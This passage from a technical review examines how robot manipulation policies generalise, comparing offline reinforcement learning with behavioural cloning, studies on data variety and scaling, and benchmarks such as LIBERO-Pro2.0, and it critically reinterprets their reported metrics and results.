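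The remedies resemble those for value functions. Fujimoto and colleagues cite several methods that estimate the model's uncertainty and keep the policy where the model is reliable. An engineer might train several models and reject plans for which their predictions differ. This also rejects unfamiliar plans that would have worked, and it doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake. Replanning after every action limits how long the arm follows a bad plan, but it cannot help once the cup has fallen.

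### Are the values still the main obstacle?

Park and colleagues argue that errors in value estimates are not the main cause of failure on many tasks. An offline method can fail because its value estimates are wrong, because training does not turn good estimates into a good policy, or because the policy performs badly in states that the data do not cover. To separate the first two causes, they independently varied the amount of data used to train the value function and the policy, in 15,488 training runs across eight simulated environments.

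The method for turning values into a policy often mattered more than the method for learning them. One common method, *advantage-weighted regression*, copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those with high values. Another adjusts the policy's actions to raise their estimated value, with a penalty for straying from the data. With the same IQL values, the first scored 99 on a simulated walking robot and the second 191. The second did about as well or better in 15 of 16 settings. Weighted copying can only produce actions that lie between recorded ones, whereas the second method can go slightly beyond them. Some extrapolation is therefore useful, as long as the penalty limits it. *VGFM* (2026) also combines value-raising adjustments with a penalty, applying both at every step of a flow policy.

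To study unfamiliar states, Park and colleagues took policies trained offline with IQL on six simulated tasks and let them continue learning through live interaction. During this learning, the researchers measured how far each policy's actions were from an expert's in three sets of states: those in the training data, held-out states from the same dataset, and those the policy visited itself. In many tasks, only the error in states the policy visited itself fell, and this error was also the best predictor of performance. The policies had apparently already learned most of what they could about the recorded states. They still had the problem that cloned policies have when small errors take them off the expert's path.

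The value function sometimes contained information about unfamiliar states that the policy had not used. Park and colleagues adjusted each action slightly during a rollout to raise its estimated value, without retraining, and performance improved in many tasks. This should not have helped if the estimates were worthless in those states. Adding noise to the expert's actions during recording also helped, because the benefit of covering more states outweighed the harm from poorer actions.

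Value estimates were still the main limit in one maze task with long routes and rare rewards. They may also be the limit when the policy has to reach many different goals, a setting in which *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the generalisation of values "a fundamental bottleneck". It found that ordinary networks spread high values too widely under several algorithms, and that a network with a more suitable structure was much more accurate. Park and colleagues' measurements do not rule this out, since either a bad value estimate or a bad policy can lead to an action far from the expert's.

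### Cloning in unseen environments

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) tested offline methods on new environments using Procgen, a set of 16 video games (including CoinRun) with computer-generated levels. Each method learned from a million recorded steps on 200 levels of a game and then played 100 new levels. Plain cloning outperformed BCQ, CQL and IQL, even when half of the recordings came from a player that scored 50% as much as the expert, where offline reinforcement learning should have had the advantage.

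When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level with the same kind of mixed recordings, the offline methods matched or outperformed behavioural cloning on most games. The implementations of the offline methods therefore worked, and the difficulty came from learning from many environments at once.

Cloning also did better on the training levels, and with mixed recordings all the methods lost a similar amount on new ones. Cloning's lead on new levels therefore seems to come mostly from learning the training levels better. This limits how far Park and colleagues' conclusion applies. Their offline policies had little left to learn about the recorded states, but each policy had only one environment to learn.

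Training on a wider variety of levels helped every method. With the dataset fixed at a million steps, raising the number of training levels from 200 towards 100,000 greatly improved scores on new levels. Using ten times as many steps from the same 200 levels improved them only slightly. In a second test, on a simulated shopping website, cloning from human demonstrations also had the highest success rate on new instructions.

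### Recent results on robots

Value learning can still outperform cloning when the recordings are varied but mediocre. Jauhri, Prasad and Chalvatzaki (2026), in *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers*, generated their data in simulation by randomising the settings of a simple hand-designed controller for a wheeled robot with two arms. A version of IQL that evaluates whole action chunks learned to combine the best parts of these attempts. In simulation, it outperformed the original controller, cloning and several other offline methods. It succeeded 98% of the time at going through a door, 80% at the drawer task and 78% at opening a cupboard while putting an object inside. On the real robot, without further training, it succeeded 80% of the time with the drawer and 68% with the cupboard.

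*ROVE* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, learns only how good each state is and does not score actions. It can therefore also learn from videos of people, which contain no robot actions.

Other recent systems start with offline training and then let the robot test its estimates. *Value as Memory* (2026) begins with offline reinforcement learning, continues with human help, and ends with the robot practising alone. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 16 two-armed robots that shared one VLA. The VLA first learned from existing recordings. A variant of IQL learned the values from recorded actions only, and training then moved the VLA's actions towards higher estimated values while keeping them close to the original policy's. The robots then worked on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea, and their successes, failures and occasional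 human corrections went back into training. After typically a few hours of real-world practice, the average success rate reached 95%, well above the original policy's.

Wang and colleagues conclude that offline data alone are not enough for reliable deployment. They also warn that offline training can leave value estimates so pessimistic that they hinder later live learning, even though this pessimism protects the policy at first. The 95% figure is for tasks the robots had practised. In an unfamiliar kitchen, a robot would still have to start with its existing estimates.

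## How much does more varied data widen the range of conditions a controller handles?

More varied recordings bring more conditions inside the training distribution, but nobody can record every combination. Suppose five factors can vary around the cup arm: the type of cup, its position, the height of the table, the pattern of the tabletop and the angle of the camera. With ten settings for each, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. An engineer who starts from one base combination and changes one factor at a time needs to record only 1 + 5 × 9 = 46 of them.

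Varying one factor at a time requires fewer recordings than covering every combination, but it relies on *compositional generalisation*. The policy is trained with tall cups only on the ordinary table and high tables only with the ordinary cup, and must then pick up a tall cup from a high table. This should work if each factor affects the correct action separately. If raising the table by 10 centimetres raises the grasp by 10 centimetres wherever the cup stands, the policy can combine two corrections it learned separately. It should fail if the factors interact. For example, near the limit of its reach, the arm may have to approach a cup on a high table from a different side, a movement that neither set of recordings shows.

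### Changing one factor at a time

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, compared several ways of collecting data with the same effort, measured by how many times someone has to change a factor in the scene. Their simulation had five factors with ten settings each, as in the example.

| Scheme | What the collector does | Combinations recorded after about 50 changes |
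|---|---|---|
| L | Changes one factor, then returns it to the base setting before changing another | 46 |
| Stair | Changes one factor after another and leaves earlier changes in place | 46 |
| Diagonal | Gives all five factors new settings at once | 10 |
| Random | Draws all five settings at random | 10 |

When only two factors varied, the L, Stair and Diagonal schemes needed just 20 changes to nearly match the results of recording all 100 combinations. With five factors, every scheme did worse, and only Stair clearly outperformed random sampling. Stair was also the only scheme that improved much when the number of demonstrations rose from 500 to 1,000. A weakness of Diagonal is that each tabletop appears with only one type of cup, so a policy can use either as a cue for the other. Xing and colleagues' policies failed in a similar way when each viewpoint appeared with only one task.

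The researchers then had a real arm put a fork in a container in an office kitchen. Four settings for each of five factors make 1,024 combinations, of which the L scheme covers 16. They recorded ten demonstrations of each of those 16, trained a policy on them, and tested it on pairs of changes that had never appeared together in training. It succeeded in 59 of 90 tests. A policy trained on the same number of demonstrations, all at the base setting, succeeded in 22.

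Both policies had also trained on BridgeData V2, an existing collection of robot recordings. Without it, the L policy succeeded in 28 of 90 tests instead of 59. The drop was larger in tests that moved the fork. In the 36 tests that moved the fork and changed something else, the policy succeeded 20 times with the older recordings and once without them. In the 54 tests that left the fork in place, it succeeded 39 times with them and 27 times without.

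The arm did worst with the pair that combined a new fork position and a new table height, succeeding in 2 of 9 trials. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because both factors change how the arm has to grasp. With a new type of fork on a new tabletop, it succeeded in 8 of 9. Varying one factor at a time therefore seems adequate for changes of appearance, but engineers should record more combinations when several factors change how the arm has to move.

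In two other kitchens, the Stair policy succeeded in 31 of 40 trials and the L policy in 24, while the policy trained without variation succeeded once. Without BridgeData V2, Stair never succeeded and L succeeded 11 times. There were too few trials, and the results were too inconsistent, to establish that Stair is the better scheme on real robots, but the results do show that variation helps.

### More rooms or more recordings?

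Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, used the variation already present in real places and everyday objects instead of choosing separate factors to vary. People recorded demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, so they didn't need to bring a robot to each place. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, the researchers recorded about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each place.

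Researchers trained diffusion policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pairs of a place and an object, then tested them in eight new places with two new objects in each. Testers gave each step of the task up to 3 points, and the researchers scaled the total so that a perfect score was 1. To limit bias, they picked the policy for each rollout at random and kept the starting conditions the same for every policy.

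The gap to a perfect score roughly followed a *power law*,

1 − score ≈ β · Xᵅ

where X is the number of pairs and α is negative. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, which the researchers extended to predict that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs for a score of 0.99. In a separate run with 32 pairs, the policy scored 0.933. If both points lie on the same curve, α is about −0.5, so each doubling of the number of pairs removes about 30% of the remaining gap, and halving the gap takes nearly four times as many pairs.

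Lin and colleagues did not test the prediction. They had only six points per curve, which they considered too few to estimate a lower limit on the gap. If the policy would always fail in some places, perhaps because of glare on the camera, and these failures alone lowered the average score by 0.02 points, no number of pairs would bring the score to 0.99.

Repeated demonstrations helped much less than new places and objects. With 8, 16 and 32 place-object pairs, policies stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per pair. In the largest dataset, which covered 64 objects in 16 places, a policy trained on 6,400 demonstrations did no better than one trained on 800. The researchers therefore recommend visiting as many places as possible with one new object in each. They tried this on two further tasks, using 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations per pair, and four people recorded the data in one afternoon.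 In new places with new objects, the policies folded towels 87.5% of the time and unplugged chargers 90% of the time.

The paper describes such a policy as able to work in any new environment, but tests in eight places can't show that. A policy that failed completely in one place out of ten would still have a 43% chance of encountering no such place in eight. The policies also relied on visual training from outside these recordings, because they started from DINOv2, an image network that other researchers had pre-trained. On the pouring task, this policy scored 0.90, while the same network scored 0.03 when trained from scratch and 0 when pre-trained but not adjusted to the task. Gao and colleagues had a similar result with two other fixed image networks, which succeeded in at most 2 of 27 tests, compared with 15 for the policy they trained on BridgeData V2 and their own recordings.

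An engineer also cannot tell from a single curve for "places" which feature of a new place helped. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) addresses this by using a separate curve for each factor to guide data collection.

### A hundred homes

Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0, ran a comparable experiment with longer household tasks. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the policy on recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots in 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 places. The researchers trained each version on the same number of distinct samples, so a version with more places had fewer samples from each. They then tested every version in mock homes that were not in the training data. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, put items in a drawer, put laundry in a basket and make a bed. Its score was roughly the share of steps it completed.

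Average performance generally rose with the number of places in the training data. The researchers also trained a control version on data from the test homes, and the version trained on 104 places did about as well. A low score in a new home could mean either that the home is unfamiliar or that the task is hard, and the control helps distinguish the two. If unfamiliarity had still been a large handicap at 104 places, the control should have done better.

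The version with three places had more experience than that number suggests, because it had already trained on recordings from other robots, including stationary arms in many other homes. When Black and colleagues left out this earlier training, the policy did much worse, both with all 104 places and when it trained on the test homes, so a hundred homes were not enough on their own. In the full training recipe, 97.6% of the examples in the first phase came from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks.

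Physical Intelligence has published figures for what each source of training data contributed. When told to pick up an object of an unfamiliar kind, the policy trained on all the sources chose the right one 94% of the time. This fell to 80% without images and text from the web, 67% without laboratory recordings from other robots, and 33% without data from stationary arms in other homes. With familiar kinds of object, the policy chose correctly 86% of the time with or without the web data. Since the full policy did better on unfamiliar kinds than on familiar ones, the two sets were probably not equally difficult, and only comparisons within each set are reliable.

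The policy had persistent trouble in some homes, for example with unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were physically hard for the robot to open. Training in more kitchens will help with the handles if those kitchens contain more kinds of them, but it won't make the cabinets physically easier for the robot to open.

Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, hopes to collect data from far more homes. It announced in *Project Go-Big* that it would record people's behaviour in the properties of Brookfield, a landlord with over 100,000 residential units. Homes under one landlord may resemble each other, so the number of homes could overstate how varied the recordings are.

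### Variety of what?

Gains from pre-training on other robots do not carry over to every robot. In *An Evaluation Framework for Compositional, Semantic, and Spatial Generalization in Robotics*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) built MESA, a set of simulated tests for single-arm and two-arm robots. They compared π0 with a policy of the same design that had not been pre-trained on robot data. π0's pre-training had included robots similar to both kinds.

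| Average success | Without robot pre-training | With robot pre-training (π0) |
|---|---|---|
| Single arm | 22.8% | 31.7% |
| Two arms | 30.4% | 29.6% |

With a single arm, pre-training helped on all five kinds of test. With two arms, it made little difference on most tests, but π0 did worse on unfamiliar examples of familiar objects, at 23.9% against 28.6%. A policy apparently does not always benefit from recordings from a similar robot.

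Wilcox and colleagues also added recordings of extra tasks to the training data while keeping the number of training steps fixed. π0 improved from 42.2% to 54.4% with objects in new positions but fell from 11.6% to 8.7% on new kinds of object. π0.5 did slightly worse on four of the five tests. More demonstrations of the original tasks helped almost every time.

This result is compatible with that of Lin and colleagues, who added places and objects for one task and then tested that task with new places and objects. In MESA, the added variety was in the tasks, and the tests mostly changed something else. Because the number of steps was fixed, adding tasks also meant less training on each original task. An engineer who expects a controller to face new kitchens should therefore record data in more kitchens rather than rely on more tasks in the same kitchen.

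Another kind of variety comes from the policy's own mistakes. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) let a version of π0.5 attempt tasks in simulation, collected its failures, and used a motion planner to compute how to recover from them. They then added the corrected runs to the training data. This is close to DAgger, with the planner in place of the human expert. They call their full method Adaptive Failure-Informed Learning (AFIL) and tested it on unfamiliar objects and cluttered scenes.

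| Task | Successful runs only | With corrected failures | Full AFIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an unfamiliar cylinder | 14.7% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| Stack cubes in a cluttered scene | 16.0% | 41.3% | 48.0% |
| Sort unfamiliar fruit in a cluttered scene | 10.7% | 54.7% | 64.0% |

It is surprising that the corrected runs helped so much with unfamiliar objects, because they mainly add recoveries rather than new objects. They probably helped because a policy is more likely to miss its first grasp of an odd shape, and one trained on recoveries can try again.

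However, the corrected runs also enlarged the dataset, adding 1,000 runs to the original 1,500. In a fairer comparison, Zheng and colleagues kept the total at 1,500 and replaced half of the successful runs with corrected failures. Success rates on three tasks rose from 71.3% to 74.0%, from 60.0% to 82.5% and from 39.3% to 46.0%. These tests used familiar conditions, so they do not show how much of the gain on unfamiliar objects came from more data.

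The full method also uses the uncorrected failures. A second action generator learns to reproduce them, and at each step of generating an action, the method subtracts a multiple of this generator's prediction from the main generator's. The multiple is α(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two predictions and α sets the overall strength. When a good and a bad attempt begin with the same reach towards the object, θ is close to zero and the method subtracts almost nothing. On a real arm picking up a cube, adding this subtraction raised successes from 25 to 46 out of 50 trials.

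### The air fryer

Most of these tests use a task that appears in the training data and change the place or the object. *π0.7* (2026) presents a later policy from Physical Intelligence that also attempts tasks for which nobody recorded demonstrations. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM like generalization flaws included* reports that the company's main example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. A person gave the robot step-by-step instructions, like those for somebody using the appliance for the first time.

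The research team searched the training data and found two relevant episodes, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup*. According to the website Live in the Future, a different robot pushed an air fryer closed in one episode, and in the other, from an open-source collection, yet another robot put a plastic bottle inside an air fryer.

There is a good case for calling this generalisation, because neither episode showed the task or the robot that performed it. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) defines compositional generalisation as solving new tasks by recombining known skills, objects and instructions, which fits the air fryer example well. The practical benefit could also be large. A policy that could apply any of ten skills to any of twenty objects could perform 200 tasks without a separate set of demonstrations for each.

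Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told BusinessGhana that once a policy can combine what it has learned in new ways, its capabilities are "going up more than linearly with the amount of data". This is compatible with the flattening curve of Lin and colleagues, because they measured success at a single task and Levine is talking about the range of tasks. Plotting the number of new tasks a policy can complete against the amount of training data would test his claim directly.

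The counterargument is that the coach did much of the recombining. A person chose the steps (open the fryer, put the potato in, close it again), and the robot only had to carry out one at a time. Pulling out the basket may be much like opening a drawer. On this view, each element of the task is familiar and only the combination is new, as with a heavy cup on a low table. According to The Decoder, coaching sessions can later train the policy to do a task without a coach, but by then the task is in its training data.

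Recombination should count as generalisation, because a policy trained on each part separately can still fail when the parts are combined. Gao and colleagues' policy was trained on every fork position and every table height, yet it failed in seven of nine new pairings. But recombination is a narrower ability than handling a mechanism unlike any in the data, and the air fryer is not evidence of that broader ability. Physical Intelligence claims only "early signs" of compositional generalisation.

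The size of the dataset makes it hard to tell how new the task was. Gao and colleagues could list every combination they had left out because they had recorded only 16. In a large collection, a search for "air fryer" misses recordings with vaguer labels, as well as recordings of drawers and ovens that work similarly. Policies of this kind also build on models trained on web pages and images, which may well include air fryers.

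Finding two similar episodes does not show that they mattered, either. To find out, the researchers would have to retrain the policy without them, and perhaps once more without any drawers. Full training takes so much computing that Black and colleagues did not repeat it for each version in their experiment on the number of homes.

Another result for π0.7 is easier to interpret. The Decoder reports that a two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts with 80% success, although the training data contained no folding by that robot. The data did include folding by other robots, so the new element was the pairing of robot and task. According to the company, experienced human operators did about as well when they first tried the task on the same robot.

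Such results are still unusual. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that most demonstrations show robots tuned to specific tasks in specific settings, and calls transfer to new objects, environments and tasks the main bottleneck for useful robots.

Benchmarks with a small, known training set give a clearer measure of recombination. On MESA's composite tasks, which join familiar subtasks in new ways, π0.5 succeeded 46.7% of the time with a single arm, compared with 62.8% on tasks from its training data. With two arms, the rates were 37.5% and 68.7%. Some of this drop may be due to task length, since a robot that has to complete two subtasks has two chances to fail. Comparing new combinations with familiar ones of the same length would separate the effect of length from that of novelty.

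## How is generalisation to new conditions tested?

A robot can fail in a new kitchen because the kitchen is unfamiliar, because the task is hard in any kitchen, or because someone knocked the camera. A good test rules out the last two explanations by changing one thing and comparing the results with trials in which nothing changed.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the cup arm can work at higher tables, so table height is the factor under test. The engineer has to know which heights the training data contain, because 95 centimetres is out of distribution only if the recordings stop below it. The engineer then raises the table and keeps the cup, its place on the table, the lighting, the camera and the instruction the same. Someone also has to check that the task is still possible, for example by guiding the arm through it by remote control, because the cup may now be out of reach.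 Finally, the engineer runs the same number of trials at a familiar height, with the same starting positions, and reports both success rates. If the arm succeeds in 45 of 50 trials at the familiar height and 30 of 50 at the new one, the *performance drop* is 90% − 60% = 30 percentage points.

### Which changes are there to test?

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, classify changes in conditions by how they affect a policy's inputs and the actions it should output. Their taxonomy, ★-Gen, covers policies that choose actions based on camera images and an instruction. A change is *visual* if it alters the first image, *semantic* if it alters the instruction, and *behavioural* if an expert would have to act differently. A change can be of one or more types, giving seven possible combinations.

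| Kind of change | The cup arm's version |
|---|---|
| Visual | The table has a new colour |
| Semantic | The instruction says "pick up the white object" instead of "pick up the cup" |
| Behavioural | The cup is full, but the camera cannot show this |
| Visual and behavioural | The cup stands further away |
| Semantic and behavioural | The scene is the same, but the instruction now says to put the cup on the shelf |
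| Visual and semantic | The cup is blue, and "the white cup" in the instruction becomes "the blue cup" |
| All three | A jug replaces the cup, and the instruction names the jug |

The taxonomy has 22 narrower *axes* within these categories, such as viewpoint, object position and rephrased instructions. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues consider the seven categories complete for this type of policy, but they say the choice of axes is subjective.

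The taxonomy is useful because it specifies how a policy should respond to each change. The policy should act exactly as before when the table is a new colour, but it must move differently to succeed when the cup is further away. An average score over both kinds of test combines these two abilities, even though a policy can have one without the other.

### A test on real robots

To try out the taxonomy, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues rebuilt a sink scene from BridgeData V2 and tested three VLAs on four tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. They ran each policy five times in each of 59 conditions, for a total of 885 trials. Four of the conditions were unchanged.

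A rebuilt scene never matches the original exactly, so even the "unchanged" trials would have involved a shift. OpenVLA, trained only on existing recordings, succeeded in 5 of 10 trials on two of the unchanged tasks. The researchers therefore recorded 10 or 50 demonstrations of each task in their own scene and continued training every policy on these and its earlier data. OpenVLA then succeeded in 8 of 10. During the tests, the researchers regularly compared the live camera image with the recorded ones and adjusted the scene when the two differed noticeably. To change only the colour of the sink, they recoloured its pixels with software before the image reached the policy.

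They also used each starting scene for two different tasks, so a policy had to use the instruction to determine whether to pick up the carrot or the knife. In LIBERO, where Zhou and colleagues found policies that ignored the instruction, the task can often be inferred from the scene alone.

Pooling the results of the three policies gives these success rates:

| What changed | Successful trials | Rate |
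|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51 of 60 | 85% |
| Colour of the plate | 31 of 45 | 69% |
| Height of the sink table | 37 of 60 | 62% |
| Extra objects or a new sink colour | 69 of 120 | 58% |
| Position of the object | 63 of 120 | 53% |
| Different verb in the instruction | 28 of 60 | 47% |
| Size or shape of the object | 14 of 60 | 23% |
| Object named by its colour | 14 of 60 | 23% |
| Position of the camera | 8 of 60 | 13% |

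Moving the camera is a purely visual change, since an expert would move the arm exactly as before. It was still the most damaging change in the table, probably because it alters the relation between where an object appears in the image and where the gripper has to go. Five of the eight successes with the new camera position came from the version of π0 on one task. It put the knife on the plate in all five trials and the carrot in none, although both tasks began from the same scene. Testing only the knife or only the carrot would have led to opposite conclusions about π0.

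The poor results with language are more surprising, because all three policies build on models trained on large amounts of text. None of the policies succeeded in any trial when the instruction described the carrot as the object with the same colour as a basketball. Scores on the different language axes also hardly correlated across policies, with an average correlation of −0.07. This estimate is imprecise because there were so few policies, but it is a reason not to combine the scores into a single "language" score.

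Even this careful test may have changed the goal as well as the spelling in one condition. That condition was meant to add a spelling mistake to "put plate in sink", but the paper lists the instruction as "put plait on plate". If the robot received those words, its 15 failures in 15 trials are not evidence about spelling.

A further study with the same taxonomy compared three policies on 17 longer tasks for a two-armed robot, with 68 changes. A VLA from Google DeepMind, which employs three of the paper's six authors, made the most progress throughout. It could still follow instructions translated into another language, while the other two policies almost always failed. However, the study ran 390 trials across 85 conditions, which is fewer than two per policy in each condition on average. The training data, thousands of hours of recordings, are also proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how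 new the conditions were.

### Forty-two changes to familiar tasks

Simulation makes much larger tests practical. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) starts from the 40 household tasks of the LIBERO benchmark and sets eight aside for evaluation. It applies 22 *static* shifts, which are in place before the robot moves, and 20 *runtime* shifts, which begin while it is working. A static shift might move the camera, narrow the opening of a container or delay every command. A runtime shift might move the object as the gripper approaches, cut the feed from one camera, or move a carried object from the gripper to another spot on the table, as if the robot had dropped it.

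The 17 policies in the test succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of nominal trials. Their average success fell to between 33.9% and 71.2% under static shifts and between 35.3% and 81.8% under runtime shifts. Six of them show the range:

| Policy | Nominal | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
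| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |

LingBot-VA and FastWAM are *world-action models*, which learn to predict how a scene will develop as well as which actions to take. The other four are VLAs.

The two lists contain different changes, so the higher averages for runtime shifts do not show that a change is easier to handle halfway through a task. Where the same kind of change appears in both, the effect of timing varies. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the place where it had to put the object had moved before the start, and 29.2% when it moved during the run. With camera changes, it succeeded 6.3% of the time when the change came before the start and 60.8% when it came during the run. A policy that has already grasped the object when the camera moves has less left to do with the new view, and in some of the runtime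 tests the camera moved back.

To check that the tasks were still possible, the researchers reviewed all 1,648 combinations of a task and a shift in six rounds. In each round they ran π0.5 twice on every combination, watched the videos, and corrected or removed any that were invalid. The results provide further evidence that the tasks were possible. In the group of tasks that involve putting groceries in a basket, 16 of the 17 policies never succeeded when another object blocked the basket during the run, but LingBot-VA succeeded every time, which shows that the test was possible. Similarly, under the static shift in the timing of commands, 15 policies succeeded at most 5% of the time, but X-VLA reached 71.7% and LingBot-VA 86.7%.

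The benchmark does not vary mass, friction or stiffness, so it can test how a policy responds to a cup in the wrong place, but not to a cup that is heavier because it is full. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues also left hidden physical changes out of their real-robot test, although their taxonomy has axes for them. Kirk and colleagues found the same bias in older benchmarks, which varied appearance and layout more often than dynamics.

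### Which policy is more robust?

FastWAM scored higher than π0.5 in nominal trials (97.8% versus 93.3%) but lower under runtime shifts (70.1% versus 73.8%). *LIBERO-Pro2.0* presents this reversal as evidence that nominal success does not predict robustness.

The reversal comes from two of the 20 shifts. When the target object moved during the run, π0.5 succeeded 50.4% of the time and FastWAM 20.7%. When the place to put it moved, the rates were 76.9% and 17.3%. FastWAM did better on most of the camera and lighting changes, and on average across the other 18 shifts it is ahead again, by about 76% to 75%. The ranking therefore depends on which shifts the benchmark includes. An engineer should give the most weight to the shifts the robot will meet, which in a kitchen with people would include moving objects.

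The gap between the two policies was wider under static shifts, and much of it came from degraded camera images. With noise, blur or similar faults, π0.5 succeeded about 92% of the time and FastWAM about 10%.

The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of shifts. MolmoAct2 and π0 had the two of the smallest drops under static shifts, and by that measure they were almost equally robust. Other measures of the same results disagree:

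| | MolmoAct2 | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal success | 97.2% | 63.8% |
| Success under static shifts | 71.2% | 38.6% |
| Performance drop | 26.0 points | 25.1 points |
| Share of nominal success kept | 73% | 61% |
| Increase in failure rate | from 2.8% to 28.8%, about 10 times | from 36.2% to 61.4%, about 1.7 times |

π0 is slightly more robust when measured by the drop in performance, but MolmoAct2 is clearly better when measured by the share of success it keeps. MolmoAct2 is much worse when measured by the increase in failures, because it rarely failed before the shift. All three figures are correct. Someone choosing between the two policies needs the success rate under the shift, which favours MolmoAct2. If they already run MolmoAct2 and have planned for one failure in 36 attempts, they need to know that failures could become ten times as frequent. Readers can calculate all of these measures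 from the two success rates, which is a good reason to publish both instead of a single robustness score.

### Do the policies use what they see?

To find out why policies failed under runtime shifts, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compared normal runs with runs in which the camera image froze just before the change. The policy kept receiving the old image for an eighth of the time it usually needed for the task. If a policy makes good use of new images, freezing them should do more harm when something has changed than when nothing has. The benchmark measures this as

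G = (S₁,live − S₁,freeze) − (S₀,live − S₀,freeze)

where S is the success rate, 1 means that a shift occurred and 0 that it did not. The average of G was negative for all five policies in the test, from −4.1 points for π0.5 to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA.

G can be negative even when a policy uses its camera images. When the target moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of runs with live images and 0% with frozen ones, so live images did help. Without a shift, the rates were 97.1% and 45.6%, a difference of 51.5 points, which gives G = 5.4 − 51.5 = −46.1. Given the other three rates, this was the highest possible G, because the success rate with frozen images under the shift cannot fall below zero. When a shift ruins a policy's performance, G is therefore low regardless of whether the policy uses its images.

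The success rates themselves are more informative. For π0.5, they show that new images can help or harm:

| Runtime shift | Live images | Frozen images |
|---|---|---|
| The carried object is suddenly elsewhere on the table | 65.3% | 19.4% |
| An obstacle appears on the path | 21.1% | 41.3% |
| The camera moves | 16.3% | 38.8% |

In the first case, π0.5 had to find the object again, and it often did. In the other two, it did about twice as well when it briefly could not see the change. The unfamiliar image apparently made it act worse than it would have without seeing the change.

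Taking new observations more often did not consistently improve performance. Across five runtime shifts that required a new plan, policies succeeded 21.6% of the time on average when they executed each action chunk in full, 24.1% when they took a new observation halfway through, and 19.2% when they did so after an eighth of the chunk. FastWAM did better with shorter intervals between observations, while another policy, Anchor-Align, did better with longer ones.

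### What a blind robot can do

A test also needs a simple baseline to show how much of a score requires skill. One experiment in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* can serve as one, although the paper presents it as a way of recovering from a disturbance. After a runtime shift, the robot stopped using its policy and, ignoring what it saw, replayed the actions from a run of the same task in which nothing had gone wrong.

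With recordings from π0.5, this replay succeeded at least 95% of the time under 9 of the 20 runtime shifts, including moving cameras, lost camera images, changed lighting and reworded instructions. When the camera moved, replay succeeded in 98.8% of runs and π0.5 itself in 16.3%. Replay failed where the right actions had changed, and never succeeded when the target moved or the carried object ended up elsewhere on the table. Replay averaged about 50% success over all 20 shifts, higher than OpenVLA (36.4%) and π0 (35.3%).

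The comparison makes replay look better than it would on a real table, because a simulator can restore a starting scene exactly. Even so, it shows that a robot can pass almost half of these runtime tests while ignoring its observations. A high score on them shows that new images did not disturb the policy, which is valuable, but not that the policy adapted. Only the shifts on which replay scores near zero test adaptation. For other kinds of controller, such as one that divides computing capacity between users, the equivalent baseline would be a fixed rule that an engineer has tuned by hand. If the learned controller does worse than that rule in new conditions, it matters little that its own performance dropped only slightly.

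Pausing the robot gave better average results than replay for all five policies in this experiment. It raised average success by 18.9 to 28.1 points for four of them and lowered it by 15.7 points for OpenVLA-OFT. However, with pausing, π0.5 had the same success rate, 93.1%, under ten different shifts, which is close to its nominal rate. This is most likely because the disturbance no longer had any effect when the robot restarted. If so, pausing is a good strategy for temporary disturbances, but this result does not show whether it helps with permanent ones.

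### Several changes at once

Real kitchens differ from the training data in more than one way. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that some combinations of shifts lower success rates much more than they would if each shift caused failures independently. π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time with a tighter container opening and 92.5% with a recoloured object. With both changes together, it succeeded 12.5% of the time, compared with about 65% if the failures were independent. The other four policies in this experiment scored between 9.2% and 12.9%. The paper concludes that robustness to single shifts does not reliably carry over to combinations.

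The combined change may instead have made seven of the test's eight tasks impossible and left one intact. That would explain why five policies with different designs all scored close to 12.5%, which is exactly one in eight. The two other combinations that the paper highlights also include the tighter opening, and their results are almost the same. The paper describes six rounds of review for single shifts but none for the combinations. If a person or a planning program completed the seven tasks, that would rule out this explanation.

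Some combinations of shifts were also easier than the individual shifts. π0.5 succeeded 19.8% of the time when an object blocked the destination, but 73.8% when something also displaced the robot's joints. An extra disturbance should not normally help, so either it happened to move the arm to an easier position, or the destination was less severely blocked in the combined test. In the latter case, comparing the two rates would not measure the effect of combining shifts.

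There is better evidence about combinations that involve recovery. π0.5 succeeded 76.9% of the time when the destination moved and 65.3% when it lost the object it was carrying, but 22.9% when both happened. If the two changes caused failures independently, the success rate would be about 50%.

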